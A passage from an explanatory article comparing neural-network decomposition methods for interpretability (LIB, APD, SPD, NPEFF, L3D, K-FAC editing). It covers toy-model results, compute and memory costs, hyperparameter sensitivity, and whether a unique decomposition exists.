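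SPD's result also depends on the weight of the importance loss. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this weight too high, W_out split into about one subcomponent per function, much as in APD. But many of these subcomponents also had a small importance for other functions, the main importance values fell far below 1, and the reconstruction error was high. They could therefore reject this decomposition without knowing the true mechanisms, if they agreed on how much error was too much.

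One way to set that limit is to estimate how much noise the unused mechanisms add to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend keeping the error no larger than this noise could plausibly cause, and checking that at least some importance values reach 1 on most inputs.

### What the network had learned

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025) later examined whether the target network really computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on APD, supervised the project.

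They traced the network's advantage to its random embedding. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but their cosine is typically about 0.03 in size, not exactly zero. If input 2 has the value 1, a small amount of it therefore leaks into output 1 through the residual stream. To get the right answer, the MLP has to cancel this leakage as well as compute the ReLU. Its actual task is

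ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, where M = I − W_E W_Eᵀ.

Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix. They found that the additional term accounts for the low error, even though it seems to make the task harder.

The simple baseline is to compute half the functions and ignore the rest. When x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6, so the baseline's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained network's error is about 0.06.

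When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing matrix and trained on clean labels, the network's error no longer fell below 0.083. When they used random mixing matrices of different sizes, the error at first fell almost in proportion to the matrix's size, then rose when the matrix became too large. A symmetric random matrix gave nearly the same results as the original embedding.

Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual stream might only help the network train, without being the source of the lower error. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with the mixing matrix, then continued training without it. The error immediately rose to 0.083 or above, whereas a network that had learned a better way to compute the ReLUs should have kept some of its advantage.

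Bhagat and colleagues also found that the directions each neuron reads from and writes to lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space defined by the positive eigenvalues of M. They built weights without training, by factorising the mixing matrix plus the identity. These weights also beat the simple strategy for some sizes of M, but they did worse than the trained weights and lacked some of their properties. Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the network.

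Bhagat and colleagues also explain why Braun and colleagues thought the solution depended little on how often the inputs are active. Braun's team had tested each network only at the frequency used to train it. When Bhagat's team tested networks across a range of frequencies, they found two solutions. The network responds similarly to all 100 features when inputs are rare, but when inputs are frequent it gives about half the features one neuron each and mostly ignores the others.

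These results make the network a weaker test of parameter decomposition. The expected answer was one mechanism per function, on the assumption that the network had found a clever way to compute 100 ReLUs. It seems instead to compute the ReLUs imprecisely and to gain its advantage by fitting a matrix that mixes all the inputs. The split of W_in still correctly shows which weights each input uses, but we can't assume that each piece computes one ReLU on its own.

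The results also affect the dispute over W_out, because the prediction that supported SPD's block came from a theory of computation in superposition, which this network probably does not perform. A single output block still seems plausible, since the neurons jointly fit one mixing matrix, but nobody has an independent account of the network detailed enough to settle it. Bushnaq and colleagues mention the critique in a footnote but still count the network among those with known mechanisms.

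### Mechanisms spread over several layers

A mechanism in a real network may span more than one layer. To test this case, Braun and colleagues kept the same task of 100 functions but divided the 50 neurons equally between two MLP layers. The network computes each function with neurons in both layers, so the mechanisms should also span both.

APD started with 200 components, allowing 100 to die. It learned components that use the right neurons in both layers, but with more errors than in the one-layer network. More components implemented two functions, and some functions needed several components.

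SPD split the input matrices of both layers into subcomponents that each serve one function. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped these subcomponents by function, which was easy because they knew which input belongs to which function, and got 100 components spanning the two layers. The output matrices together formed one block of rank 50. SPD started with 400 subcomponents, so the starting number did not predetermine the result, unlike for W_in in the one-layer network.

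The neuron contributions were close to the original ones but tended to be slightly too large. This tendency did not appear with one layer or three. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect imperfect settings.

They also trained a three-layer network with 102 functions and 51 neurons, 17 in each layer. APD had struggled with more than two layers because it was very sensitive to its settings. SPD found 102 components for the input matrices and a block of rank 51 for the output matrices, all spanning the three layers. This took more resources than the one-layer case, with 500 starting subcomponents, 128 hidden neurons instead of 16 in the networks that predict each importance, and 200,000 training steps instead of 30,000, though the results settled after about 70,000.

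The results for both the two-layer and three-layer networks depended on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues think some random starting points may be unfavourable. They do not report how many seeds succeeded, so we can't tell how reliable SPD is on these networks.

Both networks use the same task and kind of random embedding as the one-layer version, so the mixing matrix probably affects them too. Bhagat and colleagues tested only one-layer networks, however.

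### How would LIB do on these networks?

The APD and SPD papers don't test LIB on these toy models, and no published comparison seems to exist. They also don't use the modular addition and CIFAR-10 networks on which the team had tested LIB, so we can only calculate what LIB would do on the toy models.

In the pentagon network, LIB returns two perpendicular axes. Any two perpendicular axes have a mean max cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.90 with the five arrows, ignoring signs, so APD's 0.998 is a smaller improvement over chance than it seems. The larger network is a stricter test because ten perpendicular axes would score only about 0.6 against random directions in ten dimensions. On that network, APD scored 0.996 and SPD scored 1.000.

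In the compressed computation network, LIB could return at most 50 features for the layer of 50 neurons. The limit of one feature per dimension would not matter in the residual stream, which has 1,000 dimensions for 100 inputs. But all the inputs are equally common and the outputs respond to them about equally strongly, so the eigenvalues of the averaged-curvature matrix should be nearly equal. Small overlaps between the random directions could then make each LIB feature a mixture of many inputs.

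## Is the remedy per-input selection, or ablation instead of derivatives?

APD and SPD differ from LIB in several ways. They split weights instead of activations, choose components for each input instead of averaging over the data, and allow more components than a layer has dimensions. SPD also replaces derivatives with ablation. APD uses both, selecting components by their gradients and then running the network without the unselected ones. We therefore can't tell from SPD's success on toy models which change mattered. Results from other methods that make only some of these changes help to narrow it down.

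### Averaging over the data, but in weight space

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) decompose weights but still use derivatives and average over data. They use K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), the approximation behind the interaction basis. K-FAC averages activations and gradients separately. An eigenvector of the activation average and an eigenvector of the gradient average together define a rank-one matrix, and K-FAC estimates the curvature along it as the product of the two eigenvalues. A weight matrix with *p* rows and *q* columns has *pq* such pairs, one for each weight. To edit the network, they keep the highest-curvature pairs that together account for a chosen share of the total curvature, then delete the part of the weight matrix that lies along the rest.

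Merullo and colleagues aim to separate memorized text from general ability, and they don't claim that each pair is a mechanism. They argue that memorization should be at the bottom of the list, even though earlier research found that the loss curves sharply around memorized examples, because each memorized example is sharp in its own direction. Suppose each of 1,000 memorized passages has a curvature of 50 along a direction that no other input uses, while a grammar mechanism has a curvature of 1 on every input. Averaged over these passages, each passage's direction has a curvature of only 0.05, while the grammar mechanism still has 1. The paper describes the individual directions as largely cancelling, but this kind of curvature is never negative, so "diluted" is more accurate.

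The edit worked well on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. It reduced the share of memorized passages that the model completed word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the edited model completed 16.1%. With BalancedSubnet, a method that needs examples of the text to be forgotten, the model still completed 6.0% of the passages and 60.0% of the quotations. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

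The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original score on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions with the source text supplied. It kept only 74% to 86% on questions that required stored facts and 66% to 74% on mathematics. On one word problem it wrote out the same reasoning as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It could still recall most common facts, but its accuracy on who runs which company, one of the rarest relations tested, fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether arithmetic suffers because the model memorized the sums or because exact calculation needs narrowly used directions.

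Curvature may account for only part of the effect. Deleting the smallest singular values of the weight matrices (the SVD edit), which requires no data, left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations, with slightly less damage to ordinary prediction. The evidence for curvature is stronger in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the K-FAC edit left 27.7% of the quotations and the SVD edit left 39.6%. It is also stronger in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on a tenth of its images. Both edits cut the share of random labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of those images after the K-FAC edit and 58.9% after the SVD edit.

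An average over data can therefore help separate what many inputs share from what few inputs use, which is a much easier task than finding mechanisms. The edit removes a whole block of directions, so it doesn't matter whether the eigenvectors inside the block are mixtures. Likewise, in the pentagon network, the average separated the weights that matter from the free ones, even when it could not separate the five mechanisms. The edit removes rare facts along with recited passages because both have low average curvature.

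Curvature with respect to inputs seems to have a similar limit. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, starts to memorize at about the time when its curvature on validation data separates from that on training data. But the curvature at one image does not indicate how many copies of that image there are.

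### The same gradients with and without averaging

Per-example Fisher factorization (NPEFF) keeps the derivatives and drops the average. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, first posted the method in October 2023, some months before LIB, and have since revised the paper. For each input x, they compute

F(x) = average over outputs y of g gᵀ,

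where g is the gradient of log p(y | x) with respect to the weights, and the average weights each output by the probability the model gives it. A small weight change δ shifts the model's predictions on x by about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. F(x) is thus a curvature matrix for one input. Its average over the dataset is the Fisher information matrix, which K-FAC approximates.

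NPEFF looks for a shared list of directions h₁, h₂, … that can rebuild the matrix of every input:

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every cᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

The coefficient cᵢⱼ measures how strongly input i depends on direction j, and training minimizes the squared error of this fit over all inputs.

In the idealised case of the pentagon network, derivatives are enough to find the five arrows if we keep each input's derivatives separate. As calculated earlier, JᵀJ on each input is one arrow multiplied by its own transpose. A rank-one matrix like this can't be a sum of non-negative multiples of matrices built the same way from arrows in other directions. Five such components can therefore fit every input exactly only if they correspond to the five arrows. The average of the same matrices didn't single out any directions.

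F(x) is far too large to store for a real model, so Matena and Raffel compress each gradient to between 8,192 and 16,192 numbers with a random projection. They then estimate the original weight directions from the compressed ones, assuming that few weights matter for each. They tested NPEFF on a 360-million-parameter language model, SmolLM2, with 512 to 2,048 components per task. One component responded most to questions about losing weight quickly. Human judges saw a common theme in the top examples of 78% of the components when the task was sorting questions by topic and 90% when it was answering trivia questions, but in at most 3% of random groups.

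Matena and Raffel's comparison with simpler methods is the closest thing to a controlled test of averaging. G-NPEFF, a variant that needs less compute, uses only the gradient of the model's top prediction for each input. They also ran an SVD on the same gradients. Its directions are the eigenvectors of g gᵀ summed over the dataset, so they are what an averaged-curvature matrix would give, although the paper does not describe them that way. A third method clusters the gradients and assigns each input to exactly one cluster.

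Components were tested by moving the model's weights along each one's direction and measuring how much the predictions changed. The table shows how many times larger the change was on a component's top 16 examples than on random examples.

| Method | Film reviews | Question topics | User requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEFF | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| G-NPEFF | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
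| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

G-NPEFF's directions were 3 to 13 times as selective as the SVD's. Both methods work in weight space, use the same gradients and return the same number of directions. That number is well below the dimension of the space, so the cap that limited LIB can't explain the difference. But the SVD also forces its directions to be perpendicular, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that constraint from that of averaging.

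Gradient clustering also keeps the inputs separate, but G-NPEFF beat it on every task, and even the SVD beat it on film reviews. This fits the earlier point that several components must be able to share an input. Matena and Raffel looked for components whose top examples had the same correct label but different predictions, a sign of an influence that others can overrule. On user requests, which have 151 possible labels, 20.5% of NPEFF's components fit this pattern, compared with 1.8% for G-NPEFF, 0.2% for the SVD and none for clustering. The gradient of the top prediction seems to leave out most of what favoured the other answers.

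NPEFF handles two mechanisms poorly when they feed the same output. In the earlier example with mechanisms at 0° and 90°, the gradient lies at 45° when both are active. F(x) then has rank one, and NPEFF needs a third component at 45° to fit it. The gradient is the sum of the two directions, so a method that decomposes gradients instead of their squares could represent it with two components.

### Rebuilding gradients from a few directions

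Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) does this. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, published it in April 2025, between APD and SPD. For each input, L3D measures the divergence between the network's output and a reference, which is the output for another input chosen at random. It then computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights. The method learns two matrices. V_in converts a gradient into a score for each component, and the columns of V_out are the components' directions in parameter space. Across a batch, L3D keeps only the largest 10% of the scores and minimizes the relative error

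‖∇D − V_out Λ V_in ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖,

where ∇D is the gradient and Λ sets the scores outside the top 10% to zero. L3D also limits the rank of each direction. It never removes a component during training.

On the pentagon network, L3D found five directions almost parallel to the true ones. The error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features. They consider this network too easy because each weight serves only one feature, so the mechanisms don't overlap in parameter space, and they doubt that real networks are arranged this way.

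Chrisman and colleagues therefore trained a network with ten inputs, five hidden neurons and ten outputs, in which every output is a different weighted sum of the inputs, so the weights into an output serve several inputs. L3D still found one component per input, with an error of 6.4%, and the coefficients they read off the components matched the true coefficients with an r² of 0.92. In a third network, 30 inputs switched on and off in groups of five. L3D started with eight components, learned one for each of the six groups and left two unused.

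The hardest toy network squares each of its five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D again found one component per input, but with an error of 32%. Much of this error probably comes from keeping only 10% of the scores, which with five components allows an average of half a component per input.

Chrisman and colleagues also tried L3D on single blocks of two real models, with little computing power and almost no tuning. In an attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, one of 100 components was most active where "Thank" precedes "you". Most of the others also seemed interpretable to them, but the error was 40%. In part of an image classifier, the error was only 23%, but 40% of the components went unused and many of the rest were harder to interpret.

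On toy networks, per-input derivatives were enough to find roughly the right directions, even when the mechanisms overlapped. L3D and SPD both succeeded on the pentagon network, but Chrisman and colleagues report no direction or length scores for L3D to compare with SPD's.

### What derivatives can miss

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues object that L3D and NPEFF rely on local approximations, while SPD tests ablations directly. They raise much the same objection to APD's attributions.

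Gradients can miss an effect that ablation reveals. Suppose two components feed one ReLU neuron, and on some input the first contributes −3 and the second 1. The sum is −2, so the neuron is off and its slope is zero. A gradient method therefore finds no effect for either component on this input, but removing the first would leave a sum of 1 and turn the neuron on. If SPD gave both components an importance of 0, its random masks would turn the neuron on in one draw out of six, and the resulting error would train the first component's importance upwards. An importance of one third would be enough to keep the neuron off.

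Gradient methods could still find such a component from other inputs, on which the neuron is active, but they would miss it if all it did was keep neurons off. Finding out how often real networks contain components like this would take experiments, and the SPD paper doesn't test SPD against L3D or NPEFF.

Chrisman and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the SPD paper, accept that their method depends on local approximations and call it "somewhat surprising" that these work so well. They suspect the approximations work because large models have more weights than they need, which leaves the loss flat over wide regions. When they moved the squaring network's weights a long way along one component's direction, the matching output changed most, and the others began to change only at large distances. The changes in Matena and Raffel's experiment weren't infinitesimal either, and they still affected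 the intended examples most.

These tests show that a direction found from derivatives can remain specific over a larger step, but not that the network can do without the component. Neither L3D nor NPEFF defines what it would mean to remove a component. L3D scales its directions to length one and treats a direction and its opposite as the same component, and the sign of an NPEFF direction has no meaning either. The components don't add up to the network's weights, so we don't know how much of the weights belongs to each. APD and SPD address this with the faithfulness loss, which trains their components to sum to the network's weights. This difference may also affect splitting. Matena and Raffel found that general components tended to split into more specific ones when they allowed more components, and their objective has no term like the faithfulness loss to prevent this.

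### Grouping by curvature or by shared activity

A later experiment compares curvature with SPD's importance values more directly, but only for the final step of grouping subcomponents into mechanisms. William Mayner describes it in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated write-up on Goodfire's site with no stated peer review. The write-up calls VPD, the 2026 successor to SPD, "variational", whereas Goodfire calls the method adversarial. In the experiment's favour, Mayner fixed the main comparison in advance and reports that his own prediction failed.

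He took 20 finished decompositions (15 from SPD and five from VPD) of the small networks that compute many functions at once. He left the subcomponents unchanged and varied only the similarity measure used to group them. He predicted that a Fisher measure, based on the gradients of the outputs, would do best. He scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means a perfect match with the known groups and 0 means a match no better than chance.

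Grouping subcomponents that have high causal importance on the same inputs (coactivation) scored 0.99. The Fisher measure scored −0.01 and K-FAC 0.25. K-FAC usually distinguished pairs of subcomponents that belonged together from pairs that didn't (AUROC 0.94), but the clustering step lost most of this information. On the five VPD decompositions alone, K-FAC scored 0.80.

Coactivation has an advantage on these networks because each function has its own input, so the subcomponents that serve a function are almost guaranteed to switch on together. On 27 artificial decompositions where coactivation carried no information about the groups, the Fisher measure scored 0.36, K-FAC 0.31 and coactivation about 0.

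Mayner also grouped the subcomponents of a 67-million-parameter language model. His original plan required training and test texts from different documents, but the dataset doesn't record which document each text came from, so he wrote a new protocol before looking at any test results. The model's mechanisms aren't known, so he measured how well its predictions held up when only some of the groups were active. Coactivation again did best, and K-FAC did worse than even a control that ignored gradient directions. On the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups chosen through coactivation alone restored 99.9% of the lost log-probability of "her", while K-FAC's restored 0.1%. However, removing the K-FAC groups disrupted unrelated text less.

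Mayner's result supports using coactivation to group subcomponents that SPD or VPD has already found. It can't separate the effect of per-input selection from that of ablation, because causal importance involves both.

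## What does the per-input design cost, and what does it leave undecided?

LIB calculates its axes, whereas APD and SPD learn their components. For each layer, LIB averages two matrices over the data and finds their eigenvectors. A second run on the same data should give almost the same axes, unless some eigenvalues are tied, because LIB doesn't start from random values. The Jacobians take the most computation. Bushnaq and colleagues reduced it by taking derivatives only as far as the next layer and by using random signs to combine text positions.

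APD and SPD need tens of thousands of training steps, and researchers may have to repeat the training with other settings. In the SPD experiments, decomposing the pentagon network took about 164 million examples, compared with about 10 million to train it. Decomposing the network with 40 features also took 164 million, compared with 82 million to train it.

### Memory

An APD component can take as much memory as the network itself. In the network with 100 functions, the input matrix has 50 rows and 1,000 columns, or 50,000 weights. APD started with 130 components. If they can have any rank, they need 130 × 50,000 = 6.5 million numbers for this matrix alone. A rank-one subcomponent needs only a reading direction of 1,000 numbers and a writing direction of 50, so 130 of them need 136,500 numbers. That is 48 times less than the full components, but still 2.7 times as much as the original matrix.

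According to Braun and colleagues, APD's memory use grows in the worst case with the square of the number of weights, because a larger network may also need more components. For GPT2-small, with about 124 million weights, that would mean storing about 15 quadrillion numbers. They consider this case unlikely because theories of computation in superposition suggest that a network can hold many mechanisms only if most of them have low rank or occupy few layers. They say a better method could exploit this, and they also suggest building high-rank mechanisms from low-rank pieces or decomposing one layer at a time.

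SPD's subcomponents are low-rank, but its memory use still depends on how many of them a researcher starts with. In the three-layer toy network, each input matrix has 17,000 weights. SPD started with 500 subcomponents for each matrix, which take 508,500 numbers to store. The small networks that predict the subcomponents' importance add another 192,500, so the total is 41 times as many numbers as the original matrix has.

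Braun and colleagues argue that the alternatives may take even more resources. To reverse engineer a whole network with sparse autoencoders, researchers would have to train one for every layer and then work out the connections between them, without knowing in advance how large each autoencoder should be. Braun and colleagues suspect that an efficient version of APD would compare well, but they don't measure the resources either approach needs.

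### Passes through the network

APD's attributions require the slope of every output with respect to the weights, and one backward pass gives the slopes of only one output. The first of APD's two backward passes must therefore be run once for each output dimension. This takes 100 passes per training step for the network with 100 functions, and 50,000 for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

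Braun and colleagues suggest that random signs, which LIB used for text positions, might reduce this to a single pass. Suppose removing a component would change two outputs by 3 and 4. The attribution depends on the sum of the squares, 9 + 16 = 25. If we add the outputs with random signs, the total changes by 7 or 1 in size, so its square is 49 or 1, which averages 25. But each draw is far from 25, so APD would have to select components using noisy estimates.

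SPD doesn't need a separate pass for each output, but its layerwise loss adds a forward pass for every weight matrix because it masks one matrix at a time. In Bushnaq and colleagues' pseudocode, each step also runs the original network once and the fully masked network once. The three-layer toy network has six matrices to decompose, so a step takes eight forward passes. A transformer with 12 layers and six matrices in each would take 74. The layerwise loss is only there to reduce noise, so a researcher could leave it out and accept less stable training.

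### Choosing *k*

APD requires a rough estimate, *k*, of how many components each input uses. Nobody knows this number for a language model. In the toy models, the researchers generated the data, so we can compare their choice of *k* with the average number of active features per input.

| Network | Average active inputs | *k* in APD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 | 0.84 |
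| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 functions, one or two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 4 functions, hand-written weights | 0.2 | 0.222 | 1.11 |

The ratios follow no clear rule. Some active inputs have values close to zero, so APD may be able to ignore them. But even a researcher who knew the true average would not know which *k* to use.

For the network with 100 functions, Braun and colleagues set APD to select an average of 1.28 components per active input instead of 1, so that a batch would almost never contain more active inputs than APD could select components for. This leaves an average of 28 unnecessary selections for every 100 active inputs, which caused the spread-out functions mentioned earlier. When they then allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable share of the functions.

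With *k* = 1, APD split fewer functions across components, but more components computed two functions. A batch often has more active inputs than selections at this setting, so combining two functions in one component can reduce the error. In the two-layer network, restricting each component to rank one in each layer almost solved both problems, even at *k* = 1.28.

Bushnaq and colleagues call APD's results very sensitive to *k*, but Braun and colleagues say in an appendix to the APD paper that the weights of the losses matter more. Those weights also varied widely, with the simplicity loss weighted at 0.7 for the pentagon network and 20 for the network with 40 features. Braun and colleagues had less trouble with larger toy models, where features interfere less.

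Dead components also increase the memory the method needs. A component that isn't selected for any input gets no training from the minimality loss, so it has little chance to recover. Braun and colleagues therefore had to start with spare components, each of which takes as much memory as a useful one. For example, they used 50 components for 40 features and up to 200 for 100 functions.

### Setting the importance penalty

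SPD replaces *k* with the weight of the importance loss, which we call β. A simplified calculation shows what β does. Suppose a subcomponent contributes *c* to the output on some input and has importance *g*. Its mask is equally likely to be anywhere from *g* to 1, so the average squared error is *c*²(1 − *g*)²/3. If the penalty is β*g*, the total is lowest at

*g* = 1 − 1.5β/*c*²,

or at zero if this number is negative.

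With β = 0.01, a contribution of 1 gets an importance of 0.985, a contribution of 0.2 gets 0.625, and anything below about 0.12 gets zero. If we lower β to 0.0001, a contribution of 0.1 gets 0.985, so SPD treats it as a necessary part of the computation even if it is only interference from an unrelated feature. If we raise β to 0.3, even a contribution of 1 gets only 0.55, so the masks often remove a large part of something the output depends on. Bushnaq and colleagues describe these two failures for a penalty that is too small or too large.

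The formula depends on the subcomponent's contribution on the current input, not on how often the network uses it. Under averaging, a rare strong mechanism can have the same eigenvalue as a common weak one. Rare mechanisms are still hard to learn in practice. If the network uses a mechanism on one input in a million, SPD would train on only about 60 examples of it over 30,000 steps with 2,048 examples each, as in the one-layer experiment.

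Although SPD is less sensitive to β than APD is to *k*, Bushnaq and colleagues still had to change β between networks. Among the experiments that squared the importance values, β ranged from 0.000005 to 0.0001. For networks whose mechanisms nobody knows, they suggest starting with the parts we understand. In a language model's embedding matrix, for example, each vocabulary item should have its own mechanism, so a researcher can reject settings under which SPD doesn't find these mechanisms. They also recommend checking how much worse the decomposed model performs. For language models, researchers can judge the size of this drop using scaling curves, which show how performance improves with model size and training.

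### A learned importance can be wrong

SPD predicts its importance values, and a researcher may not notice when a value is too high because the output is still correct. Training catches values that are too low more easily because they raise the reconstruction error.

Such values can arise because each subcomponent's importance is predicted from its own reading alone. Suppose subcomponents A and B each contribute 1 to a neuron whose output can't exceed 1, so either is enough. Some inputs activate only A, some only B, and some both. When only A is active, its importance has to be 1. A's reading is the same when B is also active, so its predicted importance is still 1. The same is true of B, so the total importance on inputs that activate both is 2, although 1 would be enough.

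An importance function that took the readings of all the subcomponents as input would solve this example. With sparse autoencoders, a very complicated rule for when a feature is active raises doubts about whether the network really represents that feature. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is less of a problem for SPD, and that SPD should in theory work with any way of predicting importance.

Better predictions wouldn't settle which of the two subcomponents the network "really" uses when both are active. The output stays correct if the two masks always add up to at least 1, which importance values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all guarantee. If the penalty adds up the values, it is the same for all three choices. If it adds up their squares, as in most of the SPD experiments, it is half as large for the even split as for the other two. If it adds up their square roots, it is smaller for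 choosing one subcomponent. The penalty's exponent therefore determines whether we see one important subcomponent or two half-important ones.

The SPD paper mentions a related problem, self-repair, in which a network compensates for a missing part. A subcomponent can then be causally important in SPD's sense even though removing it would leave the output intact.

### Grouping the pieces

After running SPD, someone still has to group the subcomponents into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues propose using APD's description length for this but leave the algorithm to future work.

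For two rank-one pieces, the description length gives a simple rule. Take the inputs that use at least one of them, and let *j* be the share of these inputs that use both. Separately, the pieces take an average of (1 + *j*)(log₂ C + α) bits per input. As one component, they take log₂ C + 2α. Merging therefore gives a shorter description when

*j* > α / (log₂ C + α).

With 1,024 components and α = 8, the pieces should merge if they overlap on more than 44% of these inputs. With about a million components, the threshold falls to 29%, because naming a component takes more bits and merging leaves one fewer to name. The same two pieces could therefore form one mechanism in a large network and two in a small one, even if both networks use them in the same way.

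This rule relies on which inputs use each piece. Coactivation, which did best in Mayner's comparison of grouping measures, relies on the same information. We can't use the rule to determine whether two pieces that every input uses belong to the same mechanism, because their overlap is always 100%.

### Blocks that every input uses

The identity matrix and the rank-50 output block from the toy models have a similar problem. The 2×2 identity, for example, is the sum of a piece that copies the first coordinate and a piece that copies the second. It is also the sum of a piece with 0.5 in all four places and a piece with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If every input has some activity along all of these directions, both splits need two pieces on every input. The splits also have the same ranks and the same sum, so none of SPD's aims favours one over the other.

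The freedom grows quickly with rank. To split a rank-50 block into 50 rank-one pieces, we can choose any 50 independent writing directions in the block's 50-dimensional output space, and these determine the reading directions. Each writing direction has 49 free numbers, which makes 2,450 in total. Averaging has the same kind of problem when 50 eigenvalues are tied, but its axes must be perpendicular, so it has only 1,225 free numbers. Dropping the perpendicularity requirement lets SPD find overlapping mechanisms, but it also doubles the freedom inside such a block.

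Sparsity can sometimes narrow the choice of how to split a matrix. In the pentagon network with an identity matrix, the inputs to that matrix lie along five directions when features appear one at a time. We can split the matrix into two pieces so that one outputs zero along direction 1 and the other outputs zero along direction 2. Inputs with either of these features then need one piece and the others need two. If all five features are equally common, the average is 1.6 pieces, compared with 2 for a random split. But any of the ten pairs of directions gives the same average, so ten splits are tied for best.

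Bushnaq and colleagues accept that subcomponents inside an always-active block need not follow any particular basis, but argue that this doesn't matter because the subcomponents always activate together and add up to the right matrix. This argument works if the block does one job and the grouping step recovers it as one component. A researcher who interpreted the 50 subcomponents one at a time would still be studying arbitrary directions. If the block did two separate jobs on every input in the dataset, the researcher could tell them apart only with new inputs that use just one of them, or with some criterion other than sparsity.

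### A preference for single layers

Braun and colleagues want to find the structure of a network's algorithm, not of its architecture, but APD still depends on how the network is divided into layers. Its simplicity loss uses the rank of each weight matrix, which can't be defined without that division. If two networks do the same computation, one in a single layer and the other across several, APD may score the second as more complex.

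Suppose one network has a rank-one mechanism in one matrix, while another spreads the same mechanism over two matrices, with rank one in each. With 1,024 components and α = 8, the mechanism takes 18 bits to describe in the first network and 26 in the second. SPD's importance loss counts one subcomponent for the first network and two for the second, so its penalty doubles.

Neither method can respond by moving weights to another layer, because the components must add up to the original matrices, but both can assign a mechanism's weights in one layer to a different component. Braun and colleagues may have seen this in the small network with hand-written weights, which computes four wave-shaped functions, each with its own ten neurons, usually spread over two layers. Even in the best example from many runs, other components seemed to absorb some of the output weights belonging to two of the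 functions. They suggest that the simplicity loss may put too large a penalty on weights that are alone in a layer, but they also had trouble training APD on this network, so the cause is uncertain.

They would like a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on layers, and speculate that a measure of degeneracy from singular learning theory might work. Sharkey told Filan that the team was "not fully happy" with using rank, though he considered it reasonable. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest subcomponents that have one rank but span all the matrices in the network. Both methods found mechanisms that span layers in the toy models, so the preference doesn't rule out such mechanisms.

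### Is there only one right decomposition?

The answer also depends on the data. Suppose features 1 and 2 of the pentagon network always appear together with equal values. We can split their two columns of W into a piece that reads the sum of the features and a piece that reads their difference. The difference is always zero, so inputs with these features need only the first piece. SPD should therefore produce this split rather than one piece for each feature, which would require two pieces on those inputs. If a later input contained feature 1 alone, both the sum and difference pieces would matter, and a researcher who had studied only the pieces that were important on the original data would have missed part of how the network handles that input.

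Braun and colleagues make this dependence part of the definition because they want the shortest description of what the network does on its training data. This is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but less helpful for predicting what the network will do on unusual inputs.

The result also depends on how much weight each loss gets. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness, minimality and simplicity can conflict, so they decide how much each aim matters and look for the decomposition with the lowest total loss. Two researchers who weigh the aims differently could therefore get different mechanisms from the same network without either making a mistake.

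Neither paper proves that its losses have a single best solution. Braun and colleagues write that their method can recover a unique set of mechanisms only if the network has one and its mechanisms add up in parameter space. The examples above suggest that a proof would have to treat an always-active block as a single unit, and either exclude mechanisms that can replace each other or provide a rule for choosing between them.

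Sharkey was undecided whether a network has one true decomposition, and he gave Filan an example. Suppose someone designs a network by hand, and another person describes it in an equivalent way that uses more components or more complex ones. The designer might prefer the original description because it is shorter, but the longer one would still explain the network. So even a network whose designer knows every weight may have no single true decomposition.
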